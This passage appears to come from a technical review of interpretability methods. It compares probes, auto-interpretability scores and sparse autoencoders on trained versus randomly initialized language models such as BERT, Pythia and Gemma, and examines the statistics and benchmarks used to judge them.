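where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is what remains once the activations are known. A probe estimates the second term by its average surprise at the correct tag, which can't be lower than the true value. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest one. On this view, deliberately weakening a probe only makes the estimate worse.

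Under the same definition, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence itself, provided every sentence gets different activations. They can't contain more, because processing data can't add information, and they can't contain less, because the sentence could in principle be recovered from them. The argument doesn't depend on training, so a random network that keeps all sentences distinct has as much information about grammar as BERT does. Mutual information therefore can't measure what training added. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this casts doubt on probing as a way to study networks, and call for a formal definition of how easily information can be extracted.

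They also propose a more useful comparison. A control function *c* removes something from the activations, and the gain is

*I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*)).

If the control function *c* keeps only the identity of the word, the gain measures what context contributes. For example, if a probe given only the word is left with 0.4 bits of uncertainty about its tag, and a probe on BERT is left with 0.3, the estimated gain is 0.1 bits. In experiments on 11 languages, BERT's estimated information about part-of-speech tags was higher than the control's in only five. For labels of the grammatical relation between two words, it was higher in all 11, but by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that tagging isn't a very informative probing task, because the word alone usually determines the tag. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later showed that control functions and control tasks are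 nearly equivalent as criteria, in theory and in practice.

### Description length

Minimum description length gives one measure of how easily a probe can extract a property. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. In the version that is easiest to run, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any help from a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the end. With *K* possible labels and *t*₁ labels in the first block, the total is

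*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(next block | activations, probe trained on earlier blocks).

A label takes 0.15 bits to encode if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and a full bit if the probe gives it 0.5. A probe that learns the rule from a few hundred examples therefore saves bits on almost the whole dataset, while one that needs half the data to learn it saves them only on the second half.

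On the first layer of ELMo, an MLP probe got 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on control tags. The real tags took 96 kilobits to transmit and the control tags took 515, more than five times as many. Part of that difference reflects the higher error rate on control tags, but code length also reflects how slowly the probe learned. With ELMo's word embeddings, which don't depend on context, the real tags took 173 kilobits, so using the first layer reduced the code length by nearly half. Code lengths were stable across ten probe designs, whereas accuracy comparisons depended on the design.

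Voita and Titov point out that earlier researchers had been doing something similar by hand when they shrank the probe or its training set until the trained network did better. Zhang and Bowman's results suggest how large the effect would be with an untrained network. At 1% of the data, a probe on the untrained network made about five times as many errors as one on the trained network, and all of those errors would add to the code's length. *Pareto Probing* (2020) also argues that a framework which ignores the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity "may be easily gamed", and Belinkov reports that the paper recommends showing results for a range of probes.

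### Three tests on BERT and Pythia

Most of these early studies used one or two random networks, and few tested whether the differences were significant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the Monte Carlo test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. All three use ten-fold cross-validation, which trains the probe on nine tenths of the data, tests it on the rest, and repeats this until every tenth has been the test set.

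A linear probe for sentiment, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews, was much more accurate than guessing at every layer of BERT, but its accuracy was not distinguishable at any layer from that of probes on the 100 reinitialized networks.

Méloux and colleagues probed individual words for part of speech in 500 sentences of news text. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers did significantly better than the random networks. The advantage over the random networks was also much smaller than the advantage over a baseline that always gives the most common tag.

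The test on place names used ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, to predict latitude and longitude. The random networks kept Pythia-160m's trained embeddings. These embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45, meaning that they explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, possibly because pieces of place names often belong to one language or region. *R*² fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained network did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was significant by the final layers.

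Méloux and colleagues conclude that the trained model eventually encodes space beyond what its embeddings provide. The test doesn't quite show this, because the random layers made the coordinates harder to read. A trained layer with an *R*² of 0.42 would beat the random networks but still be worse than the embeddings. To show that the layers added geographical information in a linear form, the trained network would also have to beat the embeddings' *R*² of 0.45.

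### What the tests could have detected

The sentiment result could mean that BERT's layers add nothing a linear probe can use, or that the test was too weak to detect what they add. To pass at the 5% level, the trained network has to beat at least 96 of the 100 random ones. If the random networks' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the trained network needs to score about 2.5 points above their average. If its real advantage is 2 points, and its own score varies as much from sample to sample, it will pass less than 40% of the time. Drawing more random networks would hardly help, because it would estimate the threshold more precisely without lowering it. Testing on more sentences would help by reducing the variation.

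The probes may also have had too little training data. Each trained on 900 sentences, and BERT's activation vectors have 768 dimensions. By Cover's theorem, a linear boundary can separate almost any labeling of 900 points in 768 dimensions, so a probe could have fitted its training sentences perfectly even if the labels were meaningless. That tends to make its accuracy on new sentences noisy. Zhang and Bowman found that a small training set widens the average gap between trained and untrained networks, but the noise makes that gap harder to measure.

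The test for parts of speech had the opposite problem because it covered every layer. BERT has 12 layers, and with 100 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. Multiplying by 12 to correct for the number of layers gives 0.12, so no layer could pass, however large its advantage. Passing at the 0.05 level would take at least 239 random networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network would also solve the problem, with less computation.

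The baseline can also be uncertain. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to look for signs that a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. The method subtracts a baseline for ordinary differences between the two sets of text, and its one significant result had *p* = 0.0075. Braun re-estimated the baseline with different random splits of the data and found that it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the scores in the null distribution. Including that variation raised *p* to 0.0745. If the two sources of variation are independent and the ratio is 1.36, the combined spread is √(1 + 1.36²) ≈ 1.69 times that of the null distribution alone, so the result drops from 2.43 standard deviations above zero to 1.44.

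### Where trained networks clearly win

The margin between trained and untrained networks tends to be larger when the answer depends on how the parts of the input combine. Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe predicted which word each word in a sentence attaches to with 79.9% accuracy on the untrained network and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer. That difference is nearly 10 points, compared with less than 1 for part-of-speech tags.

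The board game Othello provides a clearer case. Players place discs and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on lists of legal moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They used an MLP probe to read whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time on the trained network and 26.2% of the time on a random one.

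The list of moves in an Othello game completely determines the position, but working out the position requires tracking every flip. A disc's color is hard to infer from the most recent moves alone, because several earlier moves may have flipped it. Random layers preserve the list of moves well enough for a probe to tell which squares are occupied, but the probe itself would have to learn the rules of Othello to do much better.

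The results still depended on the type of probe. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong even on the trained network, which would have suggested that training had achieved little. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that linear probes work well if the labels "black" and "white" are replaced with "mine" and "the opponent's", relative to the player about to move, because the network represents the board that way. A small gap between trained and random networks can therefore mean that the researcher has chosen the wrong labels. Adam Karvonen later found a similar result with a model trained on the text of chess games. Linear probes identified nearly every square in the trained model and did much worse on a network with random weights.

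### Information that the network may not use

A probe can be more accurate on a trained network than on every random one even if the trained network doesn't use the property being probed. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) compares networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some were trained on ordinary data and others on control data, in which a given property was useless for the task. Probes detected verb tense, and whether the subject or object was singular or plural, about as accurately in both. In experiments with artificial data, networks could encode a property well above chance even when it was pure noise for the task.

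A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov traces this problem to the procedure. The researcher trains and freezes the network before training the probe, so the probe's score doesn't depend on what the network does with the information. Interventions can test whether the network uses it. Kenneth Li and colleagues edited the Othello network's activations so that the probe would read a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on the new board. That is much stronger evidence that the network uses the board information than the probe's 1.7% error rate.

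Evidence is mixed on how often networks use the information that probes can read from them. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues, who found that properties with a short description length were more likely to guide a network's predictions. He also cites Tamkin and colleagues, who randomized the weights of specific layers before fine-tuning and found that the layers where probes scored well were not always important for learning the task.

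When a random network matches a trained network's probe score, it is just as easy to conclude wrongly that the trained network doesn't use the information. A network may rely heavily on information that it takes directly from its word embeddings, such as the fact that "dreadful" is negative. If its later layers merely pass this along, random layers above the same embeddings could match its probe score. The match would show that the trained layers hadn't made the information easier to read, but the network could still depend on it for every prediction.

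## Feature interpretability scores on trained and random language models

A probe tests for a property that the researcher chose in advance, but researchers who study SAE latents usually don't start with a particular property. They train the SAE on unlabeled activations, then check whether each latent responds to something a person could name. Any nameable pattern counts, including "responds to the word *tasks*", and an SAE trained on a random network has many latents like that.

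### How an auto-interpretability score is made

An auto-interpretability score measures how well a description of a latent predicts the latent's activity in other text. A language model writes the description from the passages where the latent is most active. A language model then uses only that description to sort test passages into those where the latent is active and those where it isn't.

This test has several versions. In detection scoring, the model judges whether a passage contains any token that activates the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model predicts how active the latent is at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so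 Heap and colleagues mainly used fuzzing, whose scores tend to agree with simulation scores.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes the judgments. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose the model rates four correctly marked passages 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and four wrongly marked ones 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The correctly marked passage has the higher rating in every one of the 16 possible pairs except 0.3 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

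A high score means the description predicts where the latent is active, at least in passages like those tested. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores when the test passages were all random than when they included some that activated the latent most strongly. A description may therefore fit a latent's strongest activations but miss the weaker ones.

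The description can also sound more meaningful than the latent is. In the initial checkpoint of Pythia-6.9B, one latent was most active on the word "papers" in passages about abrasive papers, a proofreading service and a driver's documents. The language model used to describe latents linked it to written documents, such as academic papers and court documents. The latent seems to respond to the word itself, since abrasive papers are not written documents.

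The sparsity of the units also affects the score. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories. They scored 100 units in each model by how accurately a language model classified 20 passages per unit. A model limited to eight active units per MLP layer at once scored 0.866, while an ordinary model of the same width scored 0.667. Both were trained on the same stories, so the difference came from sparsity. An SAE imposes a similar sparsity on any activations, including those of a random network.

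### Scores on random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of five Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each size they compared the trained network with its initial checkpoint, with two re-randomized versions (one of which kept the trained embeddings), and with the control that gives a token a new random embedding each time it appears. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, or 262,144 for the largest model, and kept only the 32 most active latents at each token. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens and scored 100 of its latents. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and judged the passages.

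In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew. Scores fell from the early layers to the later ones in the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, but not in the 1-billion-parameter model. Detection scoring gave similar results.

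Most of these results appear as curves, but an appendix lists AUROCs for 16 latents from each version of Pythia-6.9B, two from each of eight layers. The average is 0.85 for the trained network, 0.84 for the initial checkpoint, 0.87 for each of the re-randomized networks, and 0.49 for the control. With 16 latents, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between the trained and random networks are well within the noise.

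Reconstruction measures also didn't clearly separate the trained and random networks. Explained variance and the cosine similarity between original and reconstructed activations were broadly similar for both, and often far lower for the control. The control's reconstruction errors also tended to grow with depth, while the other versions' errors shrank. Since the control has all the trained layers, reconstruction quality seems to have depended more on whether the input was regular than on whether the layers were trained.

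Another standard measure, loss recovered, has no useful meaning for a random network. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, define it as

[*H*(SAE) − *H*(zero)] / [*H*(original) − *H*(zero)],

where *H* is the network's loss, a measure of its error in predicting the next token. The researcher measures the loss with the original activations, with the SAE's reconstruction in their place, and with zeros in their place. Suppose a trained network has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.4 with the reconstruction and 11.0 with zeros. The SAE then recovers

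(3.4 − 11.0) / (3.0 − 11.0) = 0.95.

A random network can't predict text, so its loss is at least about ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8, the loss from guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens. Replacing its activations may barely change the loss. If the loss is 10.90 with the original activations, 10.82 with zeros in their place and 10.86 with the reconstruction, the score is 0.04/0.08 = 0.5. If the reconstruction gave 10.74 instead, the score would be −1. The denominator is so small that trivial changes in loss change the score a lot. Heap and colleagues plot the score for every version but note that it makes sense only for the trained one.

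Their main comparison gave similar results under other settings. They trained some SAEs on a billion tokens, and for Pythia-160M they varied the number of latents from 16 to 128 times the width and the number active at once from 16 to 32. They also ran five random seeds on the smallest model.

One of these checks exposed a weakness in the auto-interpretability score. It used SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active at a time. These SAEs differed clearly from the standard ones in explained variance and loss recovered, but their auto-interpretability scores were similar. The score is still sensitive to some differences, since SAEs trained on just a million tokens scored slightly lower in the earliest layers and much lower in the later ones.

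### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the random networks' latents to be simpler than the trained network's, even where the scores matched. To test this, they measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. They took the passages that had served to write the description and added up the latent's activity on each distinct token. If *p* is a token's share of the total, the entropy of the distribution is

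*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

A latent that responds only to "small" has *p* = 1 for that token and an entropy of 0. If three quarters of a latent's activity falls on "small" and a quarter on "tiny", the entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 ≈ 0.81 bits. If the activity is spread evenly over eight tokens, the entropy is 3 bits. The published values must be on a smaller scale, because the control's latents respond to many different tokens and still average only 0.54.

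The table averages the 16 published latents for each version of Pythia-6.9B over the earlier layers (0, 4, 8 and 12) and the later ones (16, 20, 24 and 28).

| Version | AUROC, earlier | AUROC, later | Entropy, earlier | Entropy, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Initial checkpoint | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Re-randomized, trained embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
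| Re-randomized, including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The trained network's entropy rises sharply with depth, while the random networks' entropy stays low. Heap and colleagues found the same pattern in their full samples. Latents in the trained network's later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, but most latents in the random networks respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth. This fits the idea that random layers mostly pass on the identity of each token.

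In these 16 latents, the similar average scores also come from opposite differences in the earlier and later layers. The trained network's latents are easier to describe than the random networks' in the earlier layers (average scores of 0.92 and 0.83) and harder in the later ones (0.79 and 0.88). This is suggestive at best, because each trained average covers only eight latents and each gap is a little over twice its standard error.

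Latents that respond to a single word or symbol can score highly even in randomized networks. In the last layer sampled from the network with random layers and trained embeddings, one latent responds only to the ampersand and has an entropy of 0 and an AUROC of 1.00. In the fully re-randomized network, a latent for the word "vegetables" has an AUROC of 0.96. A language model is unlikely to make mistakes with descriptions this simple. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* also argued that latents for single tokens are the easiest to score well on.

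Some of the random networks' latents respond to several unrelated tokens. The description of one such latent lists "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", along with an attempt at a common theme, and scores 0.915. A list of unrelated words can predict a latent's activity very well, although few people would call such a list a concept.

All five passages displayed for a latent from layer 28 of the trained network are about the company Procter & Gamble, including one that opens with "an American multinational consumer goods company" before naming the founders. Llama described the latent as short fragments of words, and this description scored 0.71. To a person, the latent looks more interesting than the one for ampersands, and its low score seems to result from the poor description. The trained network's lower scores in later layers may therefore partly reflect how hard its latents are to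 describe.

Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction. The control has high entropy in every layer because its latents respond to an assortment of tokens that no description can predict. Entropy also ignores context, so a latent that responded to "bank" only in passages about rivers would have an entropy of 0, as would one that responded to every "bank". Some of the trained network's latents have both high entropy and a high AUROC. One in layer 20, which responds to parts of names such as Dunham, Jolie and Colman, has an entropy of 0.64 and an AUROC of 0.90. Heap and colleagues plotted the two measures against each other and found latents like this only in the trained network. In the random networks, latents that responded to more tokens generally had worse descriptions.

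The paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and concluded that the latents of random and trained networks were "approximately equally interpretable" by auto-interpretability scores. The version that Heap and colleagues published at ICLR in 2026 has a title about the metrics instead, and limits the finding to "many settings". They call the usual metrics useful but insufficient, and accept that some latents of trained networks clearly come from learned computation. The newer claim fits the entropy results better, because trained and random networks have latents that are about equally easy to describe but different in kind.

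### Studies where random networks score lower

Other comparisons have found differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues of a one-layer transformer, in which auto-interpretability scores clearly separated the trained network from a random one. They also cite 2024 work by Karvonen and colleagues on board games, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess transformers than from random ones.

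Heap and colleagues argue that chess is a poor guide to language. A concept such as "serendipitous" is rare in text and has its own word, so the sparse structure of the text matches its meaning. A useful chess concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, needn't be rare, and no single move in the record represents it. Their argument is plausible, but the scoring also differed. In a board game, the researcher knows the true position and can check latents against it. A latent that responded to one written move would be easy to describe but wouldn't reveal where the other pieces stood.

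Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, did without an SAE and read the residual stream one dimension at a time. They chose 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and physics terms, with 50 example tokens for each, and gave each token to the model by itself. If a dimension is positive for a share *p* of the concept's tokens and a share *q* of all other tokens, its score is

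(1 + |*p* − *q*|) / 2.

A dimension that is positive for 90% of animal words and 30% of other words would score 0.8. A concept counted as discoverable if its score reached 0.75.

| Model | Average score, random | Average score, trained | Concepts discoverable, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

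Picking the best of many dimensions raises the score expected by chance well above 0.5. With 50 tokens and random signs, *p* has a standard deviation of √(0.25/50) ≈ 0.07. The best of 2,560 dimensions will be about 3.5 standard deviations from the mean, which gives a score of about 0.62. When Nalagatla and colleagues tried random sets of 50 tokens on the trained models, the 95th percentile of scores was between 0.63 and 0.65. By that standard, the random Qwen and Gemma models were no better than chance, and the random Mistral model was slightly better.

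Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that this structure requires training and that the problem with SAEs on untrained networks doesn't apply to their method. But the gap between trained and random models may come from the embeddings. In the trained models, nearly all of the concepts could already be found in the embedding matrix, before any layer had run. The random models had random embeddings, in which "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "Tuesday", so they would probably have failed whatever their layers did. Testing a network with trained embeddings and random layers would show how much of the gap comes from the layers. The control also used only one random seed.

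In the same study, Nalagatla and colleagues plotted the value of every dimension at every layer and found a banded pattern that widened with depth. Random networks for language, images and sound all showed the same widening, so it doesn't require training. Training made the pattern less symmetrical and changed its internal bands.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies define success differently. Heap and colleagues' main score gives credit for any pattern that a description can predict, so a latent for the token "Stark" can get a perfect score. The chess study and the test of single dimensions both measure structure that the researcher chose beforehand, so a latent for one token gets no credit unless it matches that structure. A random network preserves information about its input words well, so it does well on the first kind of test. It can also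 do fairly well on the second if the words alone nearly determine the answer, as they did for verb tense in Conneau and colleagues' probes.

This doesn't explain the result from Bricken and colleagues, who also used auto-interpretability scores. Model size may help explain it, since Heap and colleagues found relatively low scores for random versions of their smallest model. They speculate that the latents of larger SAEs are more specific and so easier to describe. This is plausible because Pythia-70M has a residual stream of 512 dimensions, so its SAE has 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. The SAE for Pythia-6.9B has about five latents per token. Bricken and colleagues focused on an SAE with 4,096 latents, too few to give every token its own.

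But the smallest SAEs on Pythia-1B also had 4,096 latents, and their auto-interpretability scores were close to those of SAEs with 131,072, so having too few latents doesn't always lower the score. An SAE that is too small for the whole vocabulary might still do well by covering the most common tokens.

Greater width could also make random networks easier to interpret, because random token vectors are less similar in higher dimensions. Two random vectors in 512 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of 1/√512, or about 0.04, and a token's nearest neighbor among 50,000 others would have a similarity of about 0.19. In 4,096 dimensions, those figures fall to about 0.016 and 0.07, so a latent for one token is less likely to respond to another by accident. The Pythia models differ in depth as well as width, and their SAEs grow with the width, so these experiments can't separate the explanations.

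The two studies also trained SAEs on different activations. Bricken and colleagues used the MLP's hidden units, whereas Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, which carries a direct copy of each token's embedding. An SAE trained on a random network's residual stream could find single-token latents in that copy even if the layers had scrambled everything else. Training SAEs on both kinds of activations from the same random network would test this.

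The scores may also depend on the language model that writes the descriptions. Llama 3.1 70B, which dates from 2024, did not identify what the Procter & Gamble passages had in common, but a stronger model probably would. Better descriptions would do little for a latent for "vegetables", which already scores 0.96, but they could raise the scores of the trained network's more abstract latents. If so, the scores of trained and random networks would overlap less, without any change to the SAEs.

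## Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on random networks. Korznikov and colleagues instead used a trained network and froze part of the SAE at random values. They report that these SAEs match ordinary ones on interpretability, probing and causal editing. But their detailed results are more uneven, and the closest matches come from an SAE that could still learn a good deal or from tests that measure only the trained part.

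### What each baseline freezes

If a network uses superposition, each activation vector *x* is a sum of a few feature directions from a large set. An SAE approximates that sum with an encoder and a decoder:

*z* = *g*(*Ex* + *b*)  and  *x̂* = *Dz* + *c*.

The encoder matrix *E* has one row per latent, which determines the inputs that activate it. The columns of the decoder matrix *D* are the decoder directions, which combine to give the reconstruction *x̂*. The function *g* sets most of the list *z* to zero. In the original design *g* is a ReLU, and training minimizes

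‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|).

Newer designs control sparsity more directly. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, a TopK SAE keeps the *k* most active latents at each token, and a BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of *k* per token across a batch. The average number of active latents per token is called L0.

The frozen decoder keeps *D* random, the frozen encoder keeps *E* random, and the soft-frozen decoder learns both but keeps each column of *D* at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random initial value. Even a latent with a random encoder row responds to the inputs whose activations in the trained network point furthest along that row.

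### Recovering known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. To match the data, they gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

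When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic version, where the probability that a feature was active ranged from about three in a million to 6%, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance. The JumpReLU SAE recovered 225 features (7%) and the BatchTopK SAE recovered 297 (9%), almost all of them among the most common.

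Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features. But the 9% recovery rate overstates the failure in the realistic version, because common features account for most of the activity. If the 297 recovered features were the most common ones, they would make up about 60% of all feature activations in the data.

The version with equally common features is also unusually hard. Suppose 20 features are active, each with a strength of about 1, and an encoder that is given all the true directions measures how far the data point extends along each. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of 1/√100 = 0.1, so an inactive feature gets a false reading of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45. A reading of 1 is 2.2 standard deviations from zero. About 1.3% of the 3,180 inactive features, or some 40, exceed it by chance and so look at least as strong as a typical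 active feature.

In a larger model with 2,304 dimensions, 73,728 features (the same number per dimension) and 160 active at once, the false readings fall to about √160/48 ≈ 0.26. Only about five inactive features would look as strong as a typical active one.

A TopK SAE did much better on the test, however, so the test is not impossible for SAEs. The first version of the paper reported the failure as a finding about SAEs in general, while the latest limits it to three of the four architectures tested. TopK SAEs also minimize reconstruction error, so this objective alone can't explain why the others failed. Korznikov and colleagues regard TopK's success as an artifact of the simple data, because frozen versions of TopK remained competitive with the trained version on a real language model.

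They also ran the four architectures on a more realistic artificial dataset from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". At an L0 of 20, the TopK SAE explained 90% of the variance, and the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest match was 0.64. The BatchTopK SAE explained 80% of the variance but had an average similarity of only 0.32. The Matryoshka SAE, in which the first few latents must reconstruct the input by themselves, then a larger group, and so on, had the lowest average similarity, 0.31.

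Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got nearly the opposite ranking from their own SAEs, with Matryoshka best at recovering features. They used each latent as a detector for its closest true feature and scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall. The best Matryoshka SAEs averaged about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised probes. The two groups used different recovery measures and training settings, either of which could have changed the ranking. In both sets of results, reconstruction was a poor guide to recovery. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, a design called Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but recovered features poorly. Packing the features into fewer dimensions improved its reconstruction but made its recovery worse.

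### Results on Gemma and Llama

Korznikov and colleagues then trained ordinary and partly frozen SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Google's Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Meta's Llama-3-8B, both open language models. The SAEs had 32 latents per dimension (73,728 for Gemma) and were trained on 500 million tokens.

Besides explained variance and auto-interpretability, they used two tests from SAEBench, the suite by Karvonen and colleagues. In sparse probing, the researcher takes a labeled concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and finds the latents whose average activity differs most between examples with and without the concept. A classifier is then trained to detect the concept from only the top latent or the top five. In causal editing, the researcher swaps some latents' values between two names, such as Paris and Tokyo. The aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan but still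 answer that people there speak French.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three random seeds. The frozen decoder's directions have the same covariance as the activations, while the other random parts are uniform.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, top latent | Probing, top five | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
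| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In the paper's abstract, the baselines score 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 on both for the trained SAE. The two baseline scores come from different models, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on both tasks. The frozen decoder comes close on probing with one latent but falls well short on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse.

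The gap is also wider when the probe uses five latents. The trained SAE's probe makes about 15 errors per 100 examples, compared with 20 for the frozen decoder and 28 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues use the five-latent test to answer the objection that SAEs might represent a concept with several latents instead of one. They describe the trained SAEs' advantage as modest, at 3% to 8% across models and layers, but they measure it against whichever baseline did best in each setting.

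On layer 19 of Gemma, even the best frozen baselines trailed trained SAEs by a wider margin with one latent. A trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.813, and its best frozen version scored 0.736.

### The significance tests

The latest version of the paper adds significance tests. Korznikov and colleagues compared each of two trained architectures with five frozen variants in three combinations of model and layer, giving 30 comparisons per metric. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, in 21 for probing with the top latent, and in 20 for causal editing.

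The paper says the gap was not significant in "roughly a quarter" of the comparisons on probing and causal editing, but the counts are 19 out of 60, or nearly a third. Still, the trained SAEs had 41 significant results, whereas chance alone would produce only about three in 60 tests at the 5% level.

Splitting the counts by baseline makes the pattern clearer.

| Baseline | Probing, top latent | Causal editing |
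|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder or frozen encoder | 19 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Trained SAEs usually beat baselines with a completely random encoder or decoder, but rarely beat the one whose decoder could partly learn. One of the 24 comparisons is uninformative because a frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variance and scored exactly 50% on probing. Without it, the counts fall only to 18 and 19 out of 23.

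The comparisons without a significant difference are only weak evidence that the SAEs perform equally well, because three seeds give little statistical power. On Llama, for example, a trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.766 on probing with the top latent, while one with a frozen decoder scored 0.709. That gap of nearly six points was not significant because the trained SAE's score varied by about four points between seeds.

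### Tests that look only at the encoder

Auto-interpretability and sparse probing both depend on which inputs activate a latent. After training, the encoder alone determines this. When a sparse autoencoder with a frozen decoder scores well on these tests, it therefore does so with a trained encoder.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) showed this on a published SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions in one copy, so each latent added another latent's vector to the reconstruction. In another copy, Chanin made all the weights random and set a threshold that kept L0 about the same.

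| SAE | Probing, top five | Auto-interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Decoder shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| All weights random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

The SAE with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on auto-interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, which shows that an encoder can learn describable latents while its decoder stays partly random. The score doesn't show that random decoder directions are interpretable, because shuffling the decoder ruined causal editing but left the other two scores unchanged, including auto-interpretability.

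The frozen encoder is the proper baseline for these two tests, and it does much worse. Korznikov and colleagues report that roughly 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on auto-interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5. They call this a modest fraction, but it is still surprising that a language model can describe so many latents that come from random directions. A few of the best seem to track abstract themes, such as words for kindness and other good qualities. A researcher who showed only the best latents could make a random encoder look convincing.

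The random SAE's score of 0.694 in Chanin's table may be no better than that of a trivial strategy. In SAEBench's standard procedure, the language model judges whether the latent is active on four passages chosen because they activate it and on ten random ones. If none of the random passages activate the latent, answering "inactive" every time scores 10/14, or about 0.71.

A fully random SAE can also score well above chance on probing. Korznikov and colleagues compare their baselines with the 50% expected from guessing, but Chanin's random SAE reached 74% with five latents. Korznikov's frozen encoder got 73% and the soft-frozen decoder 72%, so neither seems to have done better than a fully random SAE. The comparison is rough because the two studies used SAEs of different sizes and somewhat different concepts. The trained SAEs in both studies got about 85%.

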